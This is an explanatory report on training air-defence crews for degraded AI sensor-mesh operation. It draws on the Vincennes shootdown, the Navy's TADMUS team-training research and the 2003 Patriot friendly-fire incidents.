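# Training air-defence crews to decide with and without an AI sensor mesh

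## What an air-defence crew decides, and what an AI sensor mesh changes

Ground-based air defence uses sensors and weapons on the ground to protect people, troops and places from aircraft, missiles and drones. Its crews must find objects in the air, work out what they are and decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to shoot. A wrong decision can let an attack through or bring down a civilian or friendly aircraft. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, which military sources also call fratricide.

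Crews have long relied on small numbers of powerful radars. Some forces are now adding an AI sensor mesh, which is a network of many sensors. Software combines their data into one picture of the sky, and AI detects and classifies the objects in it. Ukraine, for example, listens for drones with thousands of networked microphones. A mesh can give earlier warning and do much of the searching and sorting that people used to do. But part or all of it can be missing, late or unreliable, and the crew then has to work in degraded mode. Training for degraded mode begins with the decisions that crews already had to make before meshes existed.

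### One unknown aircraft

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air and missile defence, divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose a small aeroplane is flying low towards a bridge, and the nearest weapon is an Avenger, a light vehicle whose turret carries eight heat-seeking Stinger missiles. A gunner operates the turret and a team chief is in charge.

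Surveillance is the constant watch on the sky. Detection happens when a sensor picks up something of possible military interest. Here that sensor is probably a Sentinel, a towed radar that covers 360 degrees and can find small, low objects against ground clutter. A data link carries its findings to a terminal in the Avenger. As the radar repeatedly detects the aeroplane, its successive positions form a track, which is the system's record of one airborne object's position, speed, course and assigned identity.

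The crew now needs to classify the object by type, such as a helicopter, a cruise missile or a particular model of drone, and identify it as friendly or hostile. Knowing the type is not enough to identify it. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) points out that friendly and enemy countries may fly the same aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine publication *Counterair Operations* adds the target's intent as a further level of identification, and a radar return is poor evidence of intent.

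The gunner can help identify an aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Avenger's equipment gives one of three results: positive friend, possible friend or unknown. None of them means "enemy", since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to answer.

The crew next evaluates the threat by working out what the aeroplane is heading for and when it will arrive. The gunner uses a laser range finder to check whether it is close enough for a Stinger, and the team chief then decides whether to fire. In short-range units, the U.S. Army leaves both identification and the decision to engage to team and section chiefs, and requires positive visual identification of every aircraft before they engage it. The gunner cannot control the missile after launch, so an order to hold fire that arrives even a second later is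 too late. Finally, the crew checks whether the missile destroyed the target and decides whether to shoot again.

The chief makes this decision inside limits that others have set. An area air defence commander, responsible for the whole theatre of operations, lays down the criteria for identification and applies the rules of engagement, the directives on when forces may fire. The commander, or a delegated subordinate, also sets a weapons control status:

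- Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a proper order.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules.
- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

The same unanswered IFF query can therefore lead to different decisions on different days. Under "weapons free" an unknown aircraft may be a lawful target, while under "weapons tight" the crew needs positive grounds for calling it hostile. The grounds the U.S. Army lists include attacking friendly forces, breaking the airspace rules, being visibly hostile, and answering IFF incorrectly or not at all, though a missing reply is weak evidence on its own.

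Higher command also chooses how closely to control each shot. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise every engagement, while under decentralised control it monitors engagements and steps in only by exception. A unit that loses all voice, data and text contact operates autonomously under the last rules it received. Long-range missile units usually work under near-real-time control from above, but short-range crews usually do not, so the judgement of a small team is unusually important.

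### How a sensor mesh works

*Mesh Sensing for Air and Missile Defense* (Dahlgren, Bazylczyk and Karako, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, gives the fullest public account of the idea. It starts with the strengths and weaknesses of radar. A single air-defence radar can measure an object's position, speed and heading in three dimensions, by day or night and in most weather. But it sends out energy, so an enemy can detect and attack it, and it may cost millions of dollars, so there are never many. Passive sensors, such as microphones, infrared cameras and radio receivers, only collect what the target gives off or reflects. They are harder to find and can be much cheaper, but each provides much less information on its own.

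A mesh combines sensors to make up for the limits of each one. A camera or microphone gives a direction to the target but no distance. When a second sensor in another place also gives a direction, software can calculate where the two lines cross. Processors at or near each sensor reduce the raw images or sound to short reports, since sending everything would overload the network. A central program then groups reports of the same object into one track. Machine-learning software, trained on examples of how various aircraft sound or look, assigns the object a type. Headquarters and fire units all receive the same resulting picture.

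Dahlgren and colleagues expect the mesh to let radars stay silent until it indicates where to search, to detect targets behind hills because its sensors are spread out, and to lose only a small part of its coverage if one sensor is lost (graceful degradation). They simulated an attack on western Poland with 20 ballistic missiles and four hypersonic gliders. Adding 14 infrared sensors raised interceptions by five, or 26 per cent, and allowed the defence to detect and engage one of the gliders up to 3 minutes 44 seconds sooner.

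Those figures come from one scenario with deliberately generic inputs. The modellers assumed that each sensor could locate a target in three dimensions by itself, perhaps with a laser range finder attached, and that the targets flew high, where infrared cameras work best. A crew guarding a bridge against low-flying drones cannot use these figures to estimate its own gain.

Low targets are harder to cover. The team calculated that covering 99.5 per cent of Poland would take one well-placed sensor for targets at an altitude of 20 kilometres, nine for targets at 2 kilometres, and 396 for targets at 200 metres, a typical height for a drone. The calculation considers only lines of sight. Having two sensors watch every point would take more, and haze or cloud can cut an infrared camera's range by orders of magnitude. Dahlgren and colleagues also warn about the load on communications, about spoofing,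 in which an adversary feeds false information to the sensors, and about data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data from which the software learns. They conclude that a mesh should supplement radar and cannot replace it.

### What the mesh takes over

A mesh mostly automates the early steps in the sequence, as the table shows. How much of the later steps it automates depends on its design.

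| Step | What a mesh can do | What it leaves to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Surveil and detect | Watch continuously and flag objects | Notice what the mesh has missed |
| Track | Join many reports into one track | Check that the track fits a real object |
| Classify | Assign a type, often with a confidence score | Judge whether the type fits the behaviour |
| Identify | Compare the track with IFF replies and known flights | Decide whether the evidence meets the rules |
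| Evaluate the threat | Predict course, target and time of arrival | Accept or correct the prediction |
| Engage or hold fire | Suggest a weapon and a moment to fire | Make and answer for the decision |
| Assess | Show whether the track continues | Decide whether to fire again |

*System Literacy* (Bakx, 2026), an essay from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes the same shift. Operators used to find targets and do calculations within a single weapon system. With AI, they interpret and validate the machines' output, override it where necessary, and recover when something goes wrong. The essay offers no measurements, but its account fits research findings on earlier automation.

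*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes two ways of running such a system. In manual control, the operator works the equipment directly and sees the effect. In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. Automatic operation goes further than both, with the computer carrying out the task without waiting for anyone. These are regions on a scale that the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whom the review follows, divided into ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. In the middle, it suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves or, one level up, unless the operator vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it acts alone and ignores the operator. Patriot, the American long-range missile system, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode,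 and its operators can switch between them.

A crew can work at different levels of automation for different steps. A Stinger gunner who points and fires by hand may still depend on a fully automatic process to know where to point. In that case, the gunner controls the trigger but decides whether to fire based on a picture that a machine has made.

The quality of that decision depends on situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A crew builds this understanding as it follows an aeroplane from its first faint return, but has to reconstruct it when given a finished track with a label. Watching a good automatic system is also dull. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when little was happening.

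### Four ways a mesh can fail

A crew's options for dealing with a failure depend first on whether the crew knows about it. In an announced failure, the system reports the fault or the fault is obvious. In a silent failure, the system keeps producing plausible output that is wrong or incomplete.

**Total loss** is usually obvious to the crew, because the screen goes blank or the data link drops. The crew still has the radar on its vehicle or nearby, the thermal sight, IFF, eyesight, the radio, the published plan of friendly routes and times, and the rules of engagement. If the radio has failed too, the rules for autonomous operation apply. The crew mainly loses time, because it must search the whole sky instead of a sector indicated by the mesh. It may also have to switch on a radar that it would have preferred to keep silent.

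The effect of **partial loss of coverage** depends on whether the display shows it. Sensors break down, fog closes in on a valley, or part of the network drops out. If the display marks the affected area as unwatched, the crew can turn its own radar there, post a lookout and ask neighbouring units by radio what they can see. If it does not, the crew cannot tell unwatched sky from empty sky. Dahlgren and colleagues count graceful degradation as a strength, but Hawley and colleagues report the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automatic systems should not decline gracefully, because a gentle decline is hard to notice, and should signal unmistakably that they are drifting towards failure. A mesh can satisfy both positions if it keeps working after losses and shows plainly what it has lost.

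**Late data** shows a real aircraft in the wrong place. A fast jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres during a ten-second delay. Identities can also be late, so a track may still be labelled "unknown" after another unit has recognised the aircraft as a friend. A visible time stamp on each track lets the crew see the delay. Without one, the crew may find out only when it looks at the position shown and sees no aircraft. The crew can get current positions from its own radar and sights, and can check by radio whether an identity has changed.

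**Plausible but wrong output** is the clearest case of silent failure. The mesh shows a track in the normal colours, with a type and perhaps an identity, one of which is false. It may have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a drone, or swapped the labels of two aircraft that flew close together. Bakx notes that such systems often produce an answer even when their internal confidence is low. The crew can check the track by the same means as in a total loss, but has no signal that it should. A neighbouring unit looking at the same shared picture is not an independent check and will confirm the error, whereas a lookout with binoculars or a pilot on the radio might expose it. For a related reason, the U.S. Air Force advises against making any single point in the network the only channel for identification.

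A crew may skip the check partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias can also make people less attentive to other sources that contradict the machine. Time pressure is a more defensible reason to skip the check, because one that takes 20 seconds is no use against a missile that arrives in 15.

### Less practice as the mesh improves

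All four failures require manual skills, such as searching a sector, recognising an aircraft, and piecing together an identity from a flight plan and a voice on the radio. The better the mesh works, the less often a crew uses these skills, so a crew with a reliable mesh gets little practice at the work it must do when the mesh fails. According to Hawley and colleagues, operators must be able to work in both automatic and manual modes, but working in automatic mode deprives them of manual practice. Team skills can also decline, since people who each watch a screen have less need to talk to one another.

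Better technology does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. The review by Hawley and colleagues draws heavily on aviation and industrial plants, and they call many of its conclusions rules of thumb, so the size of the effect in an air-defence crew is uncertain.

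Bainbridge warned that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the work by hand. A veteran who moves to a mesh can fall back on old habits, even if they are rusty, but a recruit who learns on the mesh from the first day has none for refresher training to restore. The usual remedy is regular simulator time, but instructors can rehearse only the faults that somebody has already thought of.

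## The Vincennes shootdown and the US Navy's team-training research

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off, but several crew members came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The Navy then funded years of research into how teams make decisions under stress. The research produced several training methods useful to any air-defence crew, although its designers assumed the crew's equipment would be working.

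### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

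The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Military and civilian aircraft shared the airport. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. One of the ship's guns then jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment across the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Fogarty thought that its pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the civilian emergency frequency. The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away, less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

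| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, and later a figure of 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway | Turning off the route into an attack |

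The F-14 identification probably began when the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track moved towards the ship, but a separate IFF control kept querying the area around the airport because an operator had to move its range setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The supervisor attributed the reply to the airliner and announced an F-14, and another crew member labelled it "F-14" on the large shared display.

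Aegis itself never linked a Mode II reply to the track. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture up to date for the commanders, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but remained convinced that it was an F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Aboard the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members recalled judging that it was an airliner, though the officer in charge of their watch did not recall hearing them.

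In the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. The large displays could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to check the report had to look at a small read-out on an individual console. The captain's air-warfare adviser had that read-out in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. He told the investigators that he trusted the people who made the report.

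Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. With their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The specialists described the coordinator's error as "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously makes new evidence fit it. Their explanation was an inference, since they arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations for the altitude reports. The coordinator might have confused the range and altitude figures on his read-out, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

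Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an attacker could also climb, follow an airway or send a civilian code, and the aircraft had not answered the warnings. Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on what his crew told him, but might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

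The mistaken picture also persisted after the engagement. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed the points on which Fogarty's findings contradicted him.

The ship held the Navy's highest readiness ratings, although it had missed two exercises that normally prepared ships for the Gulf because it departed in a hurry. Fogarty wanted the large displays to be able to show altitude, and IFF queries to follow the selected track automatically. He also wanted crews to practise among civilian traffic, for instance with target drones that imitate airliners close to simulated attackers. Crowe added that a supervisor should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just before firing.

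### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy's research programme was called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint effort by Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando. Earlier programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. TADMUS researchers instead studied which decisions mattered most, how stress affected them, and how training and better displays could help.

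Researchers worked on displays alongside training. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe a prototype display they built around the way experienced officers reason, after tests showed that existing systems served those officers poorly. According to Johnston, Paris and Smith, researchers spent the first seven years showing the separate effects of training and decision support before planning to combine them.

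### How the training works

**Event-based scenarios.** In a free-running exercise, the situation instructors want to see may never arise. Designers of event-based scenarios therefore start with a behaviour, such as reporting evidence that contradicts an accepted identification. They write an event that calls for that behaviour, set when it will happen, and list the responses that count as good. Observers score the crew at that moment, and instructors return to that event in the debrief. Because every crew faces the same events, instructors can compare crews and see whether a crew has improved.

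An exercise based on the Vincennes shootdown might have an airliner climb out of a shared airport while a role-player reports a fighter. Two minutes later, the IFF display would show only a civilian code. Observers would record whether the operator reported the code, whether anyone compared it with the earlier report, and whether the leader reconsidered the identification.

Stress exposure training has three stages. Trainees first learn what stress does to them, such as narrowing their attention, and how to recognise it. They then practise ways of coping, such as controlling their breathing, deciding which task comes first, or repeating a procedure until it needs little thought. Finally, they practise the real task under stress. Instructors raise the noise, time pressure or number of aircraft in steps, so that trainees do not just learn that they fail under pressure.

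Team members coordinate explicitly when they ask for what they need, and implicitly when they supply what others need before anyone asks. Explicit coordination works well when there is time to talk, but as the number of aircraft grows, the questions and answers begin to crowd the voice channels, as they did aboard the Vincennes. TADMUS trainers taught teams to notice signs of overload, move towards implicit coordination and shift work away from whoever had too much.

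Implicit coordination requires people to know what their teammates need and to understand the situation the same way. Psychologists call this a shared mental model. The leader can help build it by giving short, regular summaries of the situation. The others then need to speak only when their information differs from the summary.

In **cross-training**, team members learn one another's jobs at one of three depths. They can hear a colleague's role explained, watch the colleague at work, or do the job themselves in a simulator. An identification operator who has done the leader's job knows that a change of altitude matters more at 10 miles than at 40, and is better prepared to report one without being asked. Cross-trained members can also take over part of an overloaded colleague's work.

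**Team self-correction.** Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and other TADMUS psychologists developed team dimensional training, which guides a crew in reviewing its own teamwork. In an ordinary debrief, an instructor may instead go through the exercise minute by minute and tell the crew what it got wrong. In team dimensional training, the instructor explains four dimensions of teamwork before the exercise, and observers note examples of each while the crew works. Afterwards the instructor briefly recounts the main events and asks the crew for one example of good teamwork and one of bad for each dimension in turn. The instructor adds the observers' examples where the crew has missed something, and the crew sets goals for the next run.

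| Dimension | What the crew looks at | A question about an exercise like the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Using all sources, passing information on unasked, summarising the situation | Who had seen the civilian code, and who needed to know? |
| Communication | Correct terms, complete reports, brevity, clear speech | Could listeners tell a range from an altitude? |
| Supporting behaviour | Correcting errors, offering and asking for help | Did anyone check the report of a descent? |
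| Initiative and leadership | Giving guidance, setting priorities | Who was watching the aircraft while the captain dealt with the boats? |

A crew can fire at the right target after poor teamwork, or make a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Organising the debrief by dimension of teamwork keeps the outcome from dominating the discussion and gives the crew lessons that apply to exercises with different events.

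### How observers rate a team

TADMUS researchers measured teamwork and results separately. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the two main scales, both of which run from one to seven. Observers use the Anti-Air Warfare Team Observation Measure to rate teamwork, covering communication, team orientation, leadership, monitoring, backup, feedback and coordination. They use the Anti-Air Warfare Team Performance Index to rate how well the team does its air-defence job, based on how often it behaves effectively and ineffectively. For each item, the rating form describes what teams at the bottom and top of the scale would do.

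Observers can also count messages, recording who speaks to whom and whether each message is a request, a transfer of information or an acknowledgement. Dividing transfers by requests gives an anticipation ratio, and a rising ratio suggests that members are supplying information before anyone asks. The ratio does not show whether the information was correct, so the coordinator aboard the Vincennes would have scored well for volunteering altitude reports at every opening on the voice circuit.

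Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, gives an agreement coefficient of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement) for ratings by pairs of observers in the programme's main coordination experiment. The two people who counted messages reached 85 per cent agreement after about 16 hours of practice.

### The coordination experiment

The research company Alphatech designed that experiment, whose training package was called Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT). Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty were among the lead researchers. The researchers formed 12 five-person teams from 59 military officers and one civilian, half at a Navy school in Newport, Rhode Island, and half at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Each team had a tactical action officer in charge of four subordinates, including an identification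 supervisor and a tactical information coordinator. On the Vincennes, the two crucial false reports had come from the people in those two posts.

The teams worked in a simulated combat information centre. Each scenario lasted 25 to 30 minutes and contained hostile, friendly and neutral contacts in the Gulf. The workload was low for 11 minutes, rose for the next six and then stayed high. Every team completed one high-stress and one low-stress scenario before the training phase and one of each afterwards. The high-stress scenarios had more contacts and more ambiguity. Teams never learned whether an ambiguous aircraft had been hostile, so the outcome of one scenario could not influence decisions in the next.

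Four teams formed a control group. Four received TACT: they learned the signs of stress and ways to adapt to it, watched videos of good and bad teamwork, and practised in two further scenarios. The last four received the same training plus structured updates, known as TACT+. A prompt reminded their leader every three minutes to summarise the situation, and the members learned how to use the summary. Green calculated the average ratings:

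| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| TACT | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| TACT+ | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

The trained teams improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points on both scales, and the control teams hardly changed. After adjusting for starting scores, Green found that training had a significant effect on performance (F = 5.73, p = 0.011) and on teamwork (F = 6.39, p = 0.008). Both effects were large. His figures imply that training explained about 38 per cent of the variation in performance, and 40 per cent in teamwork, that remained after accounting for starting scores and stress level.

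The exact size of the trained teams' gains is doubtful for several reasons. By Green's account, the control teams received no significant training between the two rounds, so some of the trained teams' gain may have come from their two extra practice runs. Green also treated each team's two final runs as independent observations, although runs by the same team tend to resemble each other, which can make results look more certain than they are. Two of the eight final runs by TACT teams showed dramatic improvement and contributed much of that group's gain. Different observers rated the teams in Newport and Monterey, and their scoring patterns differed in ways that Green could not explain.

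The evidence for the leader's updates is weaker than it looks in the table. The TACT+ teams ended with the highest scores, but they had started more than a point ahead. They gained only about 0.1 points more than the TACT teams, and Green did not test that difference. He did notice that the TACT+ teams improved as much under high stress as under low stress, while the TACT teams improved less under high stress.

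Two earlier experiments by Alphatech suggest the opposite. Sperry reports that in one of them, feedback about the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination but increased errors. In the other, team performance declined when the researchers added stress, risk and feedback to subordinates. Consistent with these results, Green wanted trainers to warn team members that a leader's summary is open to challenge, because a subordinate may have the one fact that contradicts it. The Vincennes crew shared a mistaken belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

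It is also unclear how much stress the experiment created. Green found no significant difference in overall scores between the high-stress and low-stress scenarios. Sperry compared the four best teams with the three worst after training and found that high stress lowered their communication and coordination skills. The better teams had higher teamwork ratings, reported a heavier workload and had more confidence in their leaders. Since the same observers rated teamwork and performance, a good general impression of a team may have raised both scores.

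### What carries over to a mesh failure

The Navy drew three conclusions from more than ten years of research. Hawley and Mares (2007) summarised them in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* when they advised the US Army on training Patriot crews. Good decisions depend on situation awareness, which depends on deep technical and tactical knowledge. Operators need practice in adapting to ambiguous situations as well as in routine drills. Ships must also train whole teams, because a team is more than a set of competent individuals.

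All three conclusions apply to a crew with an AI sensor mesh, but none comes from research with failing sensors. The operators in the TACT experiment had what Green calls an "ideal (uncluttered)" shared picture. They could be unsure what a pilot intended, but they had no reason to doubt the aircraft's position on the screen. In the simulator, as on the Vincennes, checking the display more closely would have helped a confused crew understand the situation more accurately.

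The remedy for the Vincennes error was to check a colleague's report against the display. When a sensor mesh fails silently, its output is wrong but plausible, so a closer look at the display may only strengthen the mistake. The crew has to check the mesh against an independent source. A crew that learned only the Vincennes lesson could come to trust its equipment too much.

The misplaced IFF reply is a closer parallel. It was a real signal attached to the wrong aircraft, as a mesh might swap the labels of two tracks. But the Vincennes crew could have found the conflict, because Aegis showed a civilian code and no military one. In a mesh, software may combine the evidence before anyone sees it, and a crew that sees only the final label cannot notice that two readings disagree. Training cannot make up for this unless the display shows the crew the evidence behind each label.

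The methods seem better suited to announced failures. After a total loss, a crew must redistribute its work, keep radio reports short and pass on what each person can see, and TADMUS trainers taught all of this. But the TACT researchers did not measure whether a team could search the sky, recognise an aircraft by eye or build a track from voice reports, and good teamwork does not supply those skills. A five-person team can also redistribute work more easily than the gunner and team chief of an Avenger.

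Event-based design probably transfers best, because it is a way of building an exercise, whatever the exercise contains. A designer can freeze part of the picture, delay the tracks by ten seconds or give a friendly aircraft a hostile label, and decide beforehand what the crew should notice, whom it should tell and which independent source it should check. Such a scenario would show whether a crew can cope with that fault. The TACT experiment cannot show whether practice on one fault helps with another. It also cannot show how long the benefit lasts, because the teams took their final tests immediately after training.

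Some evidence on unfamiliar problems comes from outside TADMUS. In the experiment in *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), 26 teams flew simulated missions with an uncrewed aircraft after one of three kinds of training. Some teams learned a fixed procedure, some cross-trained in their teammates' roles, and the rest had perturbation training, in which instructors disrupted the team's usual way of coordinating so that its members had to find another. All the teams then flew three test missions with new conditions. Teams with perturbation training did best on two and cross-trained teams on one, while teams that had learned a fixed procedure adapted least well. The disruptions did not affect the accuracy of the teams' sensors, but the result favours interrupting a crew's normal routine during practice over perfecting it.

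## Patriot in 2003: how crews trained to trust automation shot down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews trusted incorrect information from their equipment and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, ten days apart. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had misread equipment that was working. Investigators criticised the Patriot crews' training, but also found faults in software, radios, aircraft equipment and command arrangements that better training would not have fixed.

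### Two ways to run Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers work at screens. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps identify them and fires the missile. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director oversees the air battle.

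In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks threats, but a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets its criteria unless a person stops it, so an operator who does nothing allows the launch.

John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly, but Patriot works lower down, among many kinds of air traffic. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army from the late 1970s, helped show that its software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, because it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic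 mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army left the war confident in the system. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

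### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), ground staff tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before the flight and found it working. On the way back, the crew checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and the pilot had just begun to descend.

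A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The screen showed the symbol for one heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it did. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

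The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed without setting off a cockpit warning, most likely because it lost power. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The inquiry thought this omission made the accident more likely, although a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

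The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to send a query over the radio relay in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

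The sources also disagree about which mode the Patriot batteries were in. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a belief that both 2003 shootdowns happened in automatic mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, and that its operator accepted the computer's label and authorised the shot. The British account, in which the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, fits Scharre's version better.

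### The F/A-18

False ballistic missile tracks had been appearing on Patriot screens in Kuwait for weeks before the invasion. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes them from inside one battalion, where he was working as a television reporter. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the command post door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had had the same problem, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody had passed its experience on to units in Kuwait.

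After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard worked only while everyone remembered that returning a launcher to ready would let the system fire automatically.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion command post accepted the track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected it too. According to Riggs's sources, this battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself. According to the official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds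 U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system fired at once. The PAC-3, the newest type of Patriot missile, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead. The crews saw the target disappear from their screens and believed they had destroyed a missile.

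The official summary differs from Hawley's account on two points. According to the summary, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command post ordered a launch. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference caused a false track while the aircraft was nearby, and that the command post ordered only a change to ready. Riggs's unnamed sources support Hawley on the order. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so there are no recordings to settle the matter.

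Whether a careful crew could have noticed the error depends on which account of the track is right. A mislabelled aircraft would still have been flying at an aircraft's speed, and a Patriot operator could press a tab to see such details. The missiles launched before anyone had checked. If the track was a phantom created by interference, it might have shown a missile's speed, and checking would have reinforced the error.

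About 100 miles to the south, another battery came close to shooting down the second F/A-18 in White's flight. Its screen had first shown the jet as an unknown aircraft and then as a ballistic missile. That crew also had orders to launch, but it was farther away and had more time. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and held fire.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

By Hawley's 2007 count, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, destroying the radar but hurting nobody.

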